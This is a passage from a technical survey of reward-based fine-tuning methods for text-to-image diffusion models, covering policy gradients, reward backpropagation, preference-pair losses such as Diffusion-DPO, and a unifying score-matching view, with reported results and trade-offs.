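This clipped objective comes from proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017. A denoising step stops contributing to the update once it is $1 + \varepsilon$ times as likely as before if the image has a positive advantage, or $1 - \varepsilon$ times as likely if the advantage is negative. The limit matters most for images with a negative advantage, because training could otherwise push the model away from them indefinitely, as with negative weights on the denoising loss. Black and colleagues needed an unusually small $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001. They generated 256 images per round and used them for four updates.

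### DDPO and its reward-weighted baselines

Black and colleagues tested their method, denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), on Stable Diffusion v1.4 in 2023. One task rewarded images that compressed to small files and another rewarded images that compressed to large ones, because file size is hard to specify in a prompt. In a third task, the reward came from a predictor of aesthetic quality trained on 176,000 human ratings. In the last, the vision-language model LLaVA described each image, and the reward measured how well the description matched the prompt.

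On the first three tasks, Black and colleagues compared DDPO with two online versions of reward-weighted training, one using exponential weights and the other training only on the top tenth of the images. With the same number of reward evaluations, DDPO reached clearly higher rewards on every task. They published reward curves but no table of final rewards, so the exact size of the gap can only be estimated. In a separate test of DDPO with the prompt "wolf", the predicted aesthetic quality rose from 5.95 to 6.63 on a scale from 1 to 10 after 20,000 reward evaluations.

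The reward-weighted versions generated 10,000 images per round, so they trained on much staler data than DDPO did. To check whether this explained the gap, Black and colleagues split the reward-weighted runs into more, smaller rounds. Using more rounds helped up to a point and then made results worse, and the rewards never reached DDPO's level.

Black and colleagues attribute the gap to the denoising loss, which only approximates the likelihood. That is probably not the whole explanation, because with enough data the denoising loss has the same optimum as the likelihood. Advantage Weighted Matching and DiffusionNFT later outperformed policy gradients using the same kind of loss. Both push the model away from below-average samples, whereas the 2023 baselines gave no sample a negative weight.

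In the LLaVA task, training on some prompts improved results on others. The prompts combined 45 animals with three activities. The base model never succeeded at some combinations, such as "a dolphin riding a bike", but it improved on them when trained on all the prompts together. Training on such a prompt alone would probably never have helped, since none of its images would earn a high reward. The improvement also carried over to new animals and to a new activity, taking an exam.

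Nearly all the images became more like cartoons, although the reward didn't specify that style. In a run on counting animals, the model learned to write the number into the picture. One image had "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles, and LLaVA treated such text as evidence of the right count. DDPO had no KL penalty, and Black and colleagues hand-picked the last version of each model before its images deteriorated.

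### DPOK's penalty and the problem with fixed data

Fan and colleagues developed DPOK at about the same time and added a KL penalty. The divergence between the two models' finished images is as hard to compute as the likelihood itself, but it can't exceed the sum of the divergences at the individual steps. Each step compares two Gaussians with the same variance, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( p_\theta(x_0 \mid c) \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}(x_0 \mid c) \big) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{\left\| \mu_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \mu_{\text{base}}(x_t, t, c) \right\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} \right].$$

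Computing the right-hand side only requires running a frozen copy of the base model on the same noisy samples. The bound can be loose because different paths may lead to the same image.

The comparison with supervised reward-weighted training used four prompts, such as "Four wolves in the park", with a separate model for each. Both methods trained on 20,000 images per prompt, with ImageReward as the reward and a penalty on distance from the base model. Neither the number of images nor the presence of a penalty therefore explains why the eight raters preferred the online version.

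Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to which images each method evaluates during training. With a fixed dataset, the model learns to imitate images the base model generated, and both the reward model and the penalty apply only to those images. If the fine-tuned model begins to produce garish colours, those images never enter the training set, so they never get a low reward. Online training evaluates the images the fine-tuned model generates and applies the penalty to them.

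The fixed dataset can't be the only cause, though. When Fan and colleagues removed the penalty from online training on "A green colored rabbit", they again saw oversaturated colours, along with unnatural shapes. ImageReward may not penalise such colours enough, in which case online training needs the penalty to limit them.

Black and colleagues later trained a single DDPO model on the same four prompts, using ImageReward as the reward and no penalty, and got higher rewards than DPOK. But for the wolf prompt, predicted aesthetic quality began to fall within 25,000 reward evaluations.

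DPOK also worked on larger sets of prompts, though training took longer and needed more tuning. On 104 image captions, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.22 to 0.55, while predicted aesthetic quality barely changed, from 5.39 to 5.43.

### Flow-GRPO

The usual flow-matching sampler is deterministic, so the same starting noise always gives the same image and a step has no useful probability. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by adding noise to the sampler. For a step of size $\Delta$ from noise level $t$, the new rule is

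$$x_{t - \Delta} = x_t - \Delta \left( v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\, \hat\epsilon \right) + \sigma_t \sqrt{\Delta}\; z, \qquad \hat\epsilon = x_t + (1 - t)\, v_\theta.$$

Here $\hat\epsilon$ is the noise the model predicts in $x_t$. The sampler removes a little more of this predicted noise than usual and adds fresh noise $z$ in its place. With small enough steps, the samples at every noise level keep the same distribution as before. Each step is Gaussian again, so the clipped update works. Setting $\sigma_t = 0$ gives back the ordinary sampler.

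The name refers to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method taken from language model training. For each prompt, the model generates a group of images, 24 in the released version, and an image's advantage is again its reward, now standardised within the group. The method therefore needs neither running averages nor a second network to predict the expected reward.

Dividing by the group's own standard deviation makes tiny differences between nearly equal images count as much as the difference between success and failure. *CANDOR* (2026) points out that Flow-GRPO's code instead divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This gives a group with small differences little influence.

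Because training images don't need to look as good as final ones, Liu and colleagues generated them with 10 sampling steps instead of the 40 used for testing, which made training more than four times as fast. Besides its large gain on GenEval, Flow-GRPO raised text-rendering accuracy from 59% to 92%. Liu and colleagues also report that it beat reward-weighted training, DPO and online variants of both by a large margin. DanceGRPO, another method from 2025, adds noise to the sampler in the same way.

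The KL penalty barely affects the GenEval score but greatly changes the images. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, compared the released models trained with and without the penalty. Under a strict version of the GenEval rules, their success rates were 91% and 92%, respectively. But every image from the model trained without the penalty had the same pale background, and different starting noise led to nearly identical compositions. That model was also noticeably worse than the base model on ten prompts, while the model trained with the penalty was noticeably worse on one.

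### Qwen-Image-2.0-RL

Most of these experiments used one reward and a small research model. Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, which Xu and colleagues described in June 2026, is a large production model trained with several rewards for two tasks.

| Task | Reward | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Alignment | Objects and their number first, then attributes, positions and actions |
| Generation | Aesthetics | Composition, lighting and texture |
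| Generation | Portrait | Attractive and correct faces, realistic skin and hair, body proportions |
| Editing | Instruction following | Whether the requested change is there and the result is coherent |
| Editing | Face identity | Whether the face still belongs to the same person |

A separate face-recognition network supplies the identity reward, and reward models trained on 1-to-5 ratings supply the others. The alignment reward stays low if an object is missing, however good the image is otherwise.

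Xu and colleagues combined the rewards after standardising each one within the group:

$$A_i = \sum_{k} w_k\, \frac{R_k(x_i, c) - m_k}{s_k},$$

where $m_k$ and $s_k$ are the group's mean and standard deviation for reward $k$. Adding up the raw rewards would have given the most influence to whichever reward varied over the widest range. The weights $w_k$ differed by type of prompt, so the portrait reward counted for more on portraits. Before training, Xu and colleagues also dropped prompts for which the base model's images all got similar rewards, since such groups contain little to learn from.

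Training on all 40 sampling steps led to over-optimisation within a few iterations. Training on a subset, mainly the noisier steps that determine the layout, slowed this down.

When Xu and colleagues used classifier-free guidance both to generate images and in the training loss, the images eventually collapsed. Without guidance in either place, the rewards rose, but the model gradually lost artistic styles and the likenesses of well-known people. Using guidance only to generate the images worked best. In 2023, Black and colleagues had found almost the opposite. In their multi-round reward-weighted runs, training without guidance in the loss quickly made the images worse. A developer with a new base model should therefore probably test training with and without guidance in the loss.

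Xu and colleagues trained one model for generation and another for editing, because training for one task could harm the other. They then trained a single student model to imitate both. At each step of its own sampling path, the student learned to match the velocity predicted by the model for the current task. In side-by-side samples, the student's images looked better than those from a model trained on all the rewards at once.

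On Qwen-Image-Bench, where an AI judge trained on ratings from 80 professional artists evaluates the images, the overall score rose from 55.23 to 57.84. The largest gains were in creative generation (6.7 points) and real-world fidelity (4.3 points), while alignment rose by only 1.6 points. The best model in the comparison, GPT Image 2, scored 64.69.

The human evidence comes from votes in public arenas, cast by people who had no part in the training. After fine-tuning, the model's Elo rating, a measure of relative strength borrowed from chess, rose from 1115 to 1193 for generation and from 1256 to 1349 for editing. By the standard Elo formula, the fine-tuned model would beat its already strong base model in about 61% of direct comparisons for generation and 63% for editing.

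The contribution of policy gradients to these results is unclear. Xu and colleagues call their framework GRPO-based, but they generated training images with a deterministic sampler, which doesn't give the step probabilities that policy gradients need. Their report gives the losses of both Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT, and the sampler fits DiffusionNFT better. Whichever loss they used, the results support online training with group-based advantages.

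### What policy gradients cost

Flow-GRPO's released configuration generates 1,152 images per round, and each needs several passes through the network. Lin and colleagues note that with many-step samplers, generating samples usually takes most of the training time and memory. Policy-gradient methods must also store every intermediate sample, because the update needs its probability. *OP-GRPO* (2026) tries to save some of this work by reusing samples from other versions of the model and correcting for the mismatch with probability ratios.

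Every step also gets the same advantage, based on the finished image. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) points out that this can reinforce a bad step whose error a later step corrected. It instead credits each step with the resulting improvement in reward, which made training converge faster. This requires a reward for a half-finished image, which *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) gets by completing the image with the deterministic sampler.

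Other variants group the steps differently. *Multi-GRPO* (2025) branches the sampling path at selected early steps, which have the most influence on the final image, and evaluates each early state using the several images generated from it. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) updates chunks of steps instead of single steps.

None of these changes removes the random noise in the training target, which is the main reason policy-gradient methods need more updates than Advantage Weighted Matching. Choi and colleagues tested a method that weights the denoising loss with positive and negative rewards. On a video model, an iteration with 256 videos took an estimated 5.8 GPU-hours, compared with 13.5 for Flow-GRPO and 14.5 for DanceGRPO. Part of the reduction came from sampling without guidance and training on fewer noise levels, which are separate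 choices from the loss. On a text-rendering task with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, their method was slightly more accurate than Flow-GRPO, at 0.95 against 0.92.

### When the extra cost pays off

Zhang and Liu examined which of Flow-GRPO's gains the base model could match by generating more images. They sampled 32 images for each of the 553 GenEval prompts, none of which appeared in training. An image counted as correct only if it met every part of the prompt and had exactly the right number of objects.

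| Skill | Base model, one image | Base model, any of 32 correct | Flow-GRPO, one image | Base images needed to match Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 84% | 100% | 98% | 4 |
| Two objects | 50% | 99% | 95% | 10 |
| Counting | 55% | 99% | 94% | 8 |
| Colours | 71% | 96% | 89% | 5 |
| Two objects with colours | 37% | 90% | 79% | 8 |
| Position | 16% | 69% | 94% | More than 128 |

In Zhang and Liu's results, picking the best of eight base-model images recovers 90% of training's gain on the first five skills and 41% of its gain on position. Human labellers in Bhatnagar's comparison also found that selection falls behind training mainly on position. Zhang and Liu selected and judged images with the same detector that had supplied the training reward, so their figures don't show how people would rate the results.

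Flow-GRPO succeeded 93% of the time on the 31 position prompts that the base model had never solved in 32 tries. This is surprising because a group with no correct image gives no direct information about what a correct image looks like. If 1% of a prompt's images are correct, 79% of groups of 24 contain no correct image.

Zhang and Liu attribute this to many prompts failing for the same reason. On those 31 prompts, when the base model drew both objects, it arranged them correctly only 5% of the time, compared with 98% after training. Words such as "left of" seem to have little effect on the base model's images. All prompts share the same network weights, so successes on easier position prompts can correct the fault for the others, much as with the dolphin on a bike. The prompt "a purple bear" had a different problem and stayed unsolved with the KL penalty in place. The base model always drew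 a toy, which the detector classed as a teddy bear, and no other prompt corrected this.

Such learning takes a lot of training. In Zhang and Liu's own run on position prompts alone, training on 26,000 images helped only about as much as one extra try per prompt. After 78,000 images, the model solved many prompts that the base model never had, starting with those whose objects had appeared in training. Zhang and Liu ran each setting only once. The fully trained Flow-GRPO model also produced about a third less variety among images for the same prompt.

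Before training, a developer can draw a few dozen images per prompt and check how many are good. If a set of eight usually contains a good image, picking the best one may be enough. Training on the selected images should then give the model much of the same gain without a policy gradient. Online training is worthwhile when good images are rare, many prompts share the same fault, and at least some of those prompts produce good images.

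When the aim is a large increase in reward, policy gradients work better than reward-weighted training on a fixed dataset or online versions of it that use only positive weights. They have mostly been slower than newer methods that also learn from bad samples through the denoising loss, without giving better results. Zhang and Liu studied only Flow-GRPO, but their explanation relies on shared weights, which the newer methods also have.

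Training on a fixed dataset remains reasonable when the reward model has learned from only a few ratings. Online training soon produces images unlike the rated ones, and the reward model's predictions for them may be wrong. If experts can't rate new images during training, the fixed dataset may be the safer choice, even if the improvement is modest.

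## Reward gradients and preference pairs as alternatives

A policy gradient uses one number from the reward model for each image. Because most reward models are neural networks, we can also compute how the reward would change if any pixel changed slightly. For a 512-by-512 colour image, that gives 786,432 derivatives. Reward backpropagation trains the diffusion model on these derivatives. Preference-pair methods train it without a reward model.

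### Passing the reward's gradient through the sampler

With a sampler that adds no noise along the way, the finished image $x_0$ depends only on the starting noise, the prompt and the network's weights. The chain rule gives the gradient of the reward with respect to the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta r = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\; J_1 J_2 \cdots J_{t-1}\; \frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial \theta}, \qquad J_s = \frac{\partial x_{s-1}}{\partial x_s}.$$

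Each term measures how the weights affect the reward through one step. The weights change $x_{t-1}$, and the remaining steps carry that change into the finished image, which changes the reward.

Computing the whole sum takes a lot of memory because the computer must keep the intermediate results of every pass through the network. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 50 steps of Stable Diffusion would need about 1 terabyte of GPU memory for a single image. Training only LoRA weights halved this. Gradient checkpointing, which stores a small part of the intermediate results and recomputes the rest when needed, reduced it to 15 gigabytes but roughly doubled the computation per update.

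ReFL, which Xu, Liu and colleagues published together with ImageReward, avoids backpropagating through the whole sampling chain. The sampler runs without tracking gradients until it reaches a randomly chosen point in the last 10 of 40 steps. The model then predicts the clean image directly, and the reward's gradient passes back through that prediction only. Xu, Liu and colleagues chose the last ten steps because ImageReward gave uniformly low rewards to predictions made before step 15, but its scores usually separated good images from bad ones after step 30. They also added a loss term on real data to slow overfitting.

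People compared ReFL with other methods by ranking the images each produced for 466 prompts from real users. All the methods started from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and used ImageReward as the reward model.

| Method | Win rate against the base model |
|---|---|
| ReFL | 58.8% |
| RAFT, one round | 49.9% |
| RAFT, three rounds | 21.0% |
| Reward-weighted training | 39.5% |

Xu, Liu and colleagues attribute the poor result of reward weighting to its weights, which lie between 0 and 1, so bad images still influence training. That could explain a small gain but not a loss, because when a model trains on its own samples, the ideal reweighted distribution never has a lower average reward than the original. Overfitting to the 20,000 training samples may have contributed, and so may the prompts, which were far more varied than the simple ones in the original experiment.

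### Why DRaFT-K stops early

Clark and colleagues first differentiated through all 50 sampling steps, a method they call DRaFT. They then tried DRaFT-K, which keeps only the gradient terms for the last $K$ steps. This saves memory and computation, and for small $K$ it doesn't need gradient checkpointing. It also gave better results, raising the HPSv2 reward from 0.270 to 0.343 with ten steps, 0.350 with five and 0.347 with one, compared with 0.303 with all 50.

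The likely reason is the product of the matrices $J_s$ in the formula. If each stretched the gradient by 10%, the computed effect of the first step would be about 107 times too large. Clark and colleagues measured gradients that grew sharply with $K$. Limiting the gradient's size improved the 50-step version, but it still performed worse than the shorter ones.

Training on the last step alone can change more than fine details because the network uses the same weights at every noise level, so what it learns at the last step also affects the earlier ones. Clark and colleagues tested this by switching on the trained LoRA weights only near the end of sampling. The images changed substantially only when the weights were active for at least the last 10 to 20 steps.

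Another version, DRaFT-LV, adds a little noise to several copies of each generated image, uses the model to remove the noise, and sums the resulting reward gradients. With two copies, training was about twice as efficient as with DRaFT-1 and needed around 10% more computation. DRaFT-LV also reached the highest HPSv2 reward of all versions, 0.354.

The three research groups disagree about how many denoising steps to differentiate through. Xu, Liu and colleagues found that training on the last step alone was very unstable, while Clark and colleagues got slightly higher rewards from it than from ReFL. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that differentiating through all steps made the model generate the same image for every prompt within two epochs. Their method, AlignProp, therefore draws the number of steps, $K$, at random between 0 and 50 for each update. After 100 epochs, it had an average HPSv2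 reward of 0.330, compared with 0.314 for $K = 10$ and 0.291 for $K = 1$. This is the reverse of Clark and colleagues' ordering. The groups used different code, prompts and training lengths, so a developer should probably try several values of $K$.

### How much faster the gradient is

Clark and colleagues report that their method maximised predicted aesthetic quality more than 200 times as fast as DDPO, which had reached a rating of 7.4 out of 10 after 50,000 reward queries. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that AlignProp was 25 times as data-efficient as DDPO. On the same four GPUs, AlignProp reached an HPSv2 reward of 0.28 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours.

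They also measured rewards on prompts that the models had not seen in training, and included reward-weighted training in the comparison.

| Method | Predicted aesthetic quality, new animals | HPSv2 reward, new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.64 | 0.286 |
| Reward-weighted training | 6.04 | 0.291 |
| DDPO | 6.82 | 0.293 |
| AlignProp | 8.71 | 0.332 |

People agreed with the ranking when they compared images from models trained on HPSv2. They preferred AlignProp to DDPO for image quality in 82.4% of 500 responses and for matching the prompt in 63.6%. They preferred it to ReFL in 71.2% and 65.0%, respectively.

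DDPO dates from 2023, and newer methods that use only the reward's value are several times faster than policy gradients. The advantage of reward gradients over today's alternatives is therefore probably much smaller than 25 or 200 times.

### When the reward has no gradient, or a misleading one

Reward backpropagation works only if the reward is differentiable. A person's live verdict has no gradient, and neither does a count of the dogs in a picture, since a tiny change to one pixel almost never changes the count. A vision-language model that generates written reasoning before its verdict is also unsuitable, because each word it generates is a discrete choice.

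When a reward isn't differentiable, developers can sometimes substitute one that is. Clark and colleagues rewrote JPEG compression in differentiable form and trained a model to generate images that compress well. They also used an object detector's confidence, which varies smoothly, to remove people from pictures of a farmers' market.

A more serious problem is that the gradient points towards whatever raises the reward fastest, including changes that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Clark and colleagues demonstrated this deliberately by training a diffusion model so that an image classifier would label its pictures of mice as cats. The fine-tuned model kept the shape of a mouse but gave it cat-like texture, which was enough to fool the classifier. A model trained on human preferences can likewise learn textures or colours that its reward model overrates.

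Fine-tuning can exploit errors in a reward without anyone intending it. With CLIP similarity as the reward, the similarity kept rising while the images got worse. Models trained on HPSv2 added detail even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. Training on HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 reward from 0.270 to 0.347, while training on PickScore raised it only to 0.288. Some of that gap may come from real differences in taste between the two datasets' raters, but some of the larger gain is probably specific to HPSv2's errors.

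Policy gradients can exploit a reward model too, but they usually take longer, which gives developers more time to notice. Clark and colleagues tried several remedies. Randomly switching off 95% of the aesthetic predictor's units during training didn't prevent near-identical images, and a bonus for variety made the images overly stylised. A KL penalty and stopping early both helped, but scaling down the LoRA weights after training worked best, and it doesn't require a new training run for each setting.

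### Turning the KL-penalised optimum into a loss on pairs

Direct preference optimisation avoids the reward model's errors by not training a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it for language models in 2023. It starts from the ideal solution of the fine-tuning problem, $p^* \propto p_{\text{base}}\, e^{r/\alpha}$. Solving that equation for the reward gives

$$r(x_0, c) = \alpha \log \frac{p^*(x_0 \mid c)}{p_{\text{base}}(x_0 \mid c)} + \alpha \log Z(c),$$

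where $Z(c)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one. If an image is more likely under the ideal model than under the base model, its reward must be high.

$Z(c)$ is impossible to compute in practice, but the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both images in a pair have the same prompt, so $Z(c)$ cancels. Putting the model being trained in place of $p^*$ gives the DPO loss for a preferred image $x^w$ and a rejected image $x^l$:

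$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[ \log \sigma\!\left( \alpha \log \frac{p_\theta(x^w \mid c)}{p_{\text{base}}(x^w \mid c)} - \alpha \log \frac{p_\theta(x^l \mid c)}{p_{\text{base}}(x^l \mid c)} \right) \right].$$

A diffusion model can't easily compute these probabilities. Wallace, Dang and colleagues, in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*, replace the probability of an image with that of a whole denoising path, and then derive an upper bound on the loss that needs only one noise level at a time. They also approximate the path by adding noise to the finished image. What remains is a comparison of denoising errors. Let

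$$\Delta(x_0) = \left\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \right\|^2 - \left\| \epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{base}}(x_t, t, c) \right\|^2,$$

which is negative when the fine-tuned model denoises the image better than the base model does. The Diffusion-DPO loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[ \log \sigma\big( -\kappa\, \big[ \Delta(x^w) - \Delta(x^l) \big] \big) \Big],$$

where the constant $\kappa$ combines $\alpha$ with the number of steps. Values between 2,000 and 5,000 worked well. At $\kappa = 5000$, suppose the error on the preferred image has fallen by 0.0001 and the error on the rejected one has risen by 0.0001. The model then implicitly gives a probability of 0.73 to the choice the person made, so very small changes in error are enough.

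Like a negative weight on the denoising loss, this loss pushes the model away from rejected images, but the push fades as the gap between the two images grows. The push is proportional to one minus the predicted probability, a factor that is 0.27 in the example and less than 0.01 once the argument of $\sigma$ reaches 5. Because the loss depends only on the gap, it can also fall while the model gets worse at denoising both images, as long as it gets worse faster on the rejected one.

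### What Diffusion-DPO achieved

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on 851,293 pairs from the later version of Pick-a-Pic. A majority of five labellers preferred the fine-tuned model's image to the original model's for 70.0% of 1,632 prompts from a standard benchmark and 64.7% of 3,200 prompts from another. The fine-tuned model also won 69% and 64% of comparisons with the full Stable Diffusion XL system, which adds a second network to refine the images and has nearly twice as many weights.

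The training images came from older models and were worse on average than Stable Diffusion XL's own. Ordinary fine-tuning on only the preferred images improved the weaker Stable Diffusion 1.5 but made Stable Diffusion XL worse. DPO helped both models. It compares the two images in each pair instead of imitating the better one, so a model can learn from a pair even when it already generates better images than either. Reward-weighted training on the same dataset would have pulled Stable Diffusion XL towards the older models' images.

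AI-generated preferences can improve the results further. When Wallace and colleagues used PickScore instead of human labels to pick the better image in each pair, the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5's win rate over its base model rose from 59.8% to 63.3%. PickScore was trained on the choices of Pick-a-Pic users, so its labels were probably a less noisy version of those choices.

### Applying the preference to every denoising step

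D3PO appeared at about the same time. In *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (2023), Yang, Tao and colleagues note that treating a full denoising path as one output would take more than 100 gigabytes of GPU memory, at about 6 gigabytes per step even with LoRA. They instead treat each step as a separate decision, as in policy-gradient training. A person compares two finished images, and every step on the preferred image's path then counts as better than the matching step on the other path:

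$$L_{\text{D3PO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[ \log \sigma\!\left( \alpha \log \frac{p_\theta(x^w_{t-1} \mid x^w_t, c)}{p_{\text{base}}(x^w_{t-1} \mid x^w_t, c)} - \alpha \log \frac{p_\theta(x^l_{t-1} \mid x^l_t, c)}{p_{\text{base}}(x^l_{t-1} \mid x^l_t, c)} \right) \right].$$

Training can update the model one denoising step at a time, so memory use no longer grows with the number of steps. However, the method needs the noisy samples from the original sampling run, whereas Diffusion-DPO can use any pair of finished images.

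The theory behind D3PO is less exact than that of DPO. Its formula for the best policy leaves out the normalising constant. That constant depends on the current noisy sample, and the two paths pass through different noisy samples, so it would not cancel as $Z(c)$ does in DPO. The proof also assumes that the final reward is almost fixed once a step is known. This is a poor assumption early in sampling, when the image is still mostly noise. Training penalises a good early step on the path to a rejected image along with the bad ones.

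Yang, Tao and colleagues nevertheless found that D3PO performed comparably to methods that used the true reward when a program chose between images by a measurable goal such as file size. With human choices, D3PO reduced deformed hands and bodies and made images safer. These are useful targets for D3PO because there was no reliable automatic way to judge hands at the time.

### Single marks and expert examples

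Many datasets contain no preference pairs. Diffusion-KTO, the method in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), needs only a like or a dislike for each image. It makes liked images more likely than under the base model and disliked images less likely. A utility function weights each image by how far its likelihood has already moved. Images improved in appeal and in how well they matched the prompt, according to both human judges and automatic measures.

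When people mark images individually as liked or disliked, the disliked images may happen to contain more cats than the liked ones, and the model may learn to avoid cats. Pairs mostly prevent this because both images show the same subject. Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to individual marks in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*.

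Their own method, Diffusion-DRO, uses only good examples. In place of rejected images from a dataset, it uses samples that the model generates during training. The loss again compares denoising errors:

$$L_{\text{DRO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[ \max\big( m,\; \Delta(x^{\text{expert}}) - \Delta(x^{\text{own}}) \big) \Big].$$

For the model's own samples, $\Delta$ measures errors against the noise that a recent copy of the model predicted. Training therefore moves the model towards the good examples and away from its own recent behaviour. The limit $m$ switches the loss off once the gap is large enough, serving the same purpose as the sigmoid in DPO.

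For "expert" examples, Wu and colleagues used the 500 images from Pick-a-Pic that HPSv2, a reward model, rated highest. In a user study, people preferred Diffusion-DRO to the base model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, in 75% of comparisons. They also preferred it to Diffusion-DPO in 57% and to Diffusion-KTO in 67%, although Wu and colleagues had first fine-tuned those two models on the same 500 images.

Much of the gain came from the selected images. Diffusion-DRO beat the original Diffusion-DPO model on 78.4% of prompts by PickScore, but on only 64.0% once Diffusion-DPO had also trained on those images. Plain fine-tuning on the 500 images also did well. Diffusion-DRO beat it on 71.2% of prompts by PickScore, but on only about 58% by ImageReward or predicted aesthetic quality.

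### What a team gives up without a reward model

A reward model can rate new images and new prompts. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) points out that training on a fixed set of pairs lacks this feedback. As with reward weighting on a fixed dataset, the loss doesn't penalise faults that first appear during fine-tuning. Without a reward model, the team also can't pick the best of sixteen images at generation time, or add unlabelled samples to the training data as in the first large experiment with reward weighting.

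In principle, a DPO model contains a reward model, because $\Delta$ estimates an image's implicit reward. Wallace and colleagues tested how well this estimate predicts people's choices in Pick-a-Pic. Their fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 64.2% for PickScore. The smaller Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached 60.8%. But rating many images this way would be slow, because they averaged over ten noise levels and ran both the base and the fine-tuned model on both images at each level, a total of 40 passes through a large network for a single pair.

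DPO also needs people to choose between images, and the model learns the average chooser's tastes. Wallace and colleagues noticed a tendency towards vivid and dramatic pictures, which not everyone wants. Personalized Preference Fine-tuning, a 2025 variant, learns a representation of each user from a few of their choices and trains the diffusion model on both the pairs and that representation. Other researchers have changed the loss. For example, DSPO derives it from the score function instead of adapting the language-model formula, according to *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025).

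### One target for most reward-based methods

Policy gradients and reward gradients look very different, but Lee, Chang and colleagues showed in *Reward Score Matching* that most of these methods train the model towards the same kind of target. Their starting point is again the KL-penalised optimum, this time at every noise level:

$$p^*_t(x_t) \propto p_{\text{base},t}(x_t)\, \exp\!\big( V_t(x_t) / \alpha \big).$$

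The value $V_t(x_t)$ is high if the noisy sample $x_t$ is likely to turn into a high-reward image. Taking the gradient of the logarithm turns the densities into score functions, which a diffusion model predicts up to sign and scale:

$$s^*_t(x_t) = s_{\text{base},t}(x_t) + \frac{1}{\alpha} \nabla V_t(x_t).$$

The ideal fine-tuned model therefore predicts what the base model would, plus a push towards noisy samples with better prospects. Training fits the model to an estimate of this target by squared error:

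$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[ C_1(t) \Big( \big\| s_\theta - (s_{\text{base}} + \gamma(t)\, \hat\Psi_t) \big\|^2 + C_2(t)\, \big\| s_\theta - s_{\text{old}} \big\|^2 \Big) \Big].$$

Here $\hat\Psi_t$ is the estimated push; $\gamma$, $C_1$ and $C_2$ set the emphasis at each noise level; and the last term keeps the model close to its recent version. Computing the exact push would require averaging over all the images that $x_t$ could become, so every method has to estimate it.

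Gradient-based estimates have low variance but are biased at high noise levels. Methods such as ReFL differentiate the reward of a one-step prediction of the clean image. When $x_t$ is mostly noise, that prediction is an average of many possible images. If a dog could end up on the left or on the right, the average contains two faint dogs, and the reward model evaluates a picture that the sampler would never produce. ReFL reduces this bias by using only the last denoising steps.

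Value-only methods such as DDPO and Flow-GRPO multiply the reward of the finished image by the noise that the sampler added at each step. On average, this gives the correct gradient at every noise level. But these methods also divide by the size of the added noise, which is tiny near the end of sampling, so their gradient estimates there have very high variance.

Existing methods already compensate for these weaknesses. Many gradient-based methods give little weight to high noise levels, and several improved policy-gradient methods give little weight to the last steps. Lee, Chang and colleagues argue that improving the estimates is better than ignoring them. They also found that some added components are unnecessary. For example, two gradient-based methods train a small extra network to correct the bias, but its effect was negligible.

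### Redesigning the existing methods

Starting several sampling runs from the same noisy sample and averaging the results can improve a value-only method. Lee, Chang and colleagues did this in TempFlow-GRPO, an extension of Flow-GRPO, and varied which sampling steps got the extra runs. For aesthetic quality, they put more runs near the end of sampling, where the estimates are noisiest, and dropped one late step that remained too noisy to be useful. For GenEval, they concentrated the runs at high noise levels, because those steps determine which objects appear and where.

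The second version reached a GenEval score of 0.97 with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using an estimated fifth of TempFlow-GRPO's training compute. That fraction is approximate because Lee, Chang and colleagues read TempFlow-GRPO's progress off a published graph instead of rerunning it on this task. They also couldn't check whether their model had moved further from the base model than TempFlow-GRPO's had. Advantage Weighted Matching and DiffusionNFT had already scored slightly higher.

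With an older 50-step model, averaging at every step would have taken too much compute. Sampling many runs at only a few steps raised the reward faster than sampling one run at every step, and it kept the fine-tuned model closer to the base model at the same reward.

Redesigned versions of the gradient-based methods used the gradient at the finished image instead of the gradient at the one-step prediction, and gave high noise levels more weight. The original methods had mostly been tested on aesthetic rewards, which depend largely on details that appear late in denoising. The originals did much worse on prompts that also required the right objects, and the redesigned versions learned considerably faster on those prompts.

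All of these tests used automatic rewards, and Lee, Chang and colleagues say that their changes don't stop models from exploiting errors in the reward. Their formula also doesn't cover Diffusion-DPO. DiffusionNFT is closely related but doesn't fit the formula exactly, because it is a form of reward-weighted training.

### Comparing the four families

For a team that already has a learned reward model, reward backpropagation is the quickest method to try, but also the most likely to exploit that model's errors. A team with a large archive of preference pairs and no reward model can start with DPO. Diffusion-DPO generates no images during training, but training on a large archive still takes a lot of computation unless the team first selects the most useful pairs, as FiFA does.

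| Family | Needed from raters | Must the reward be differentiable? | Compute cost | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
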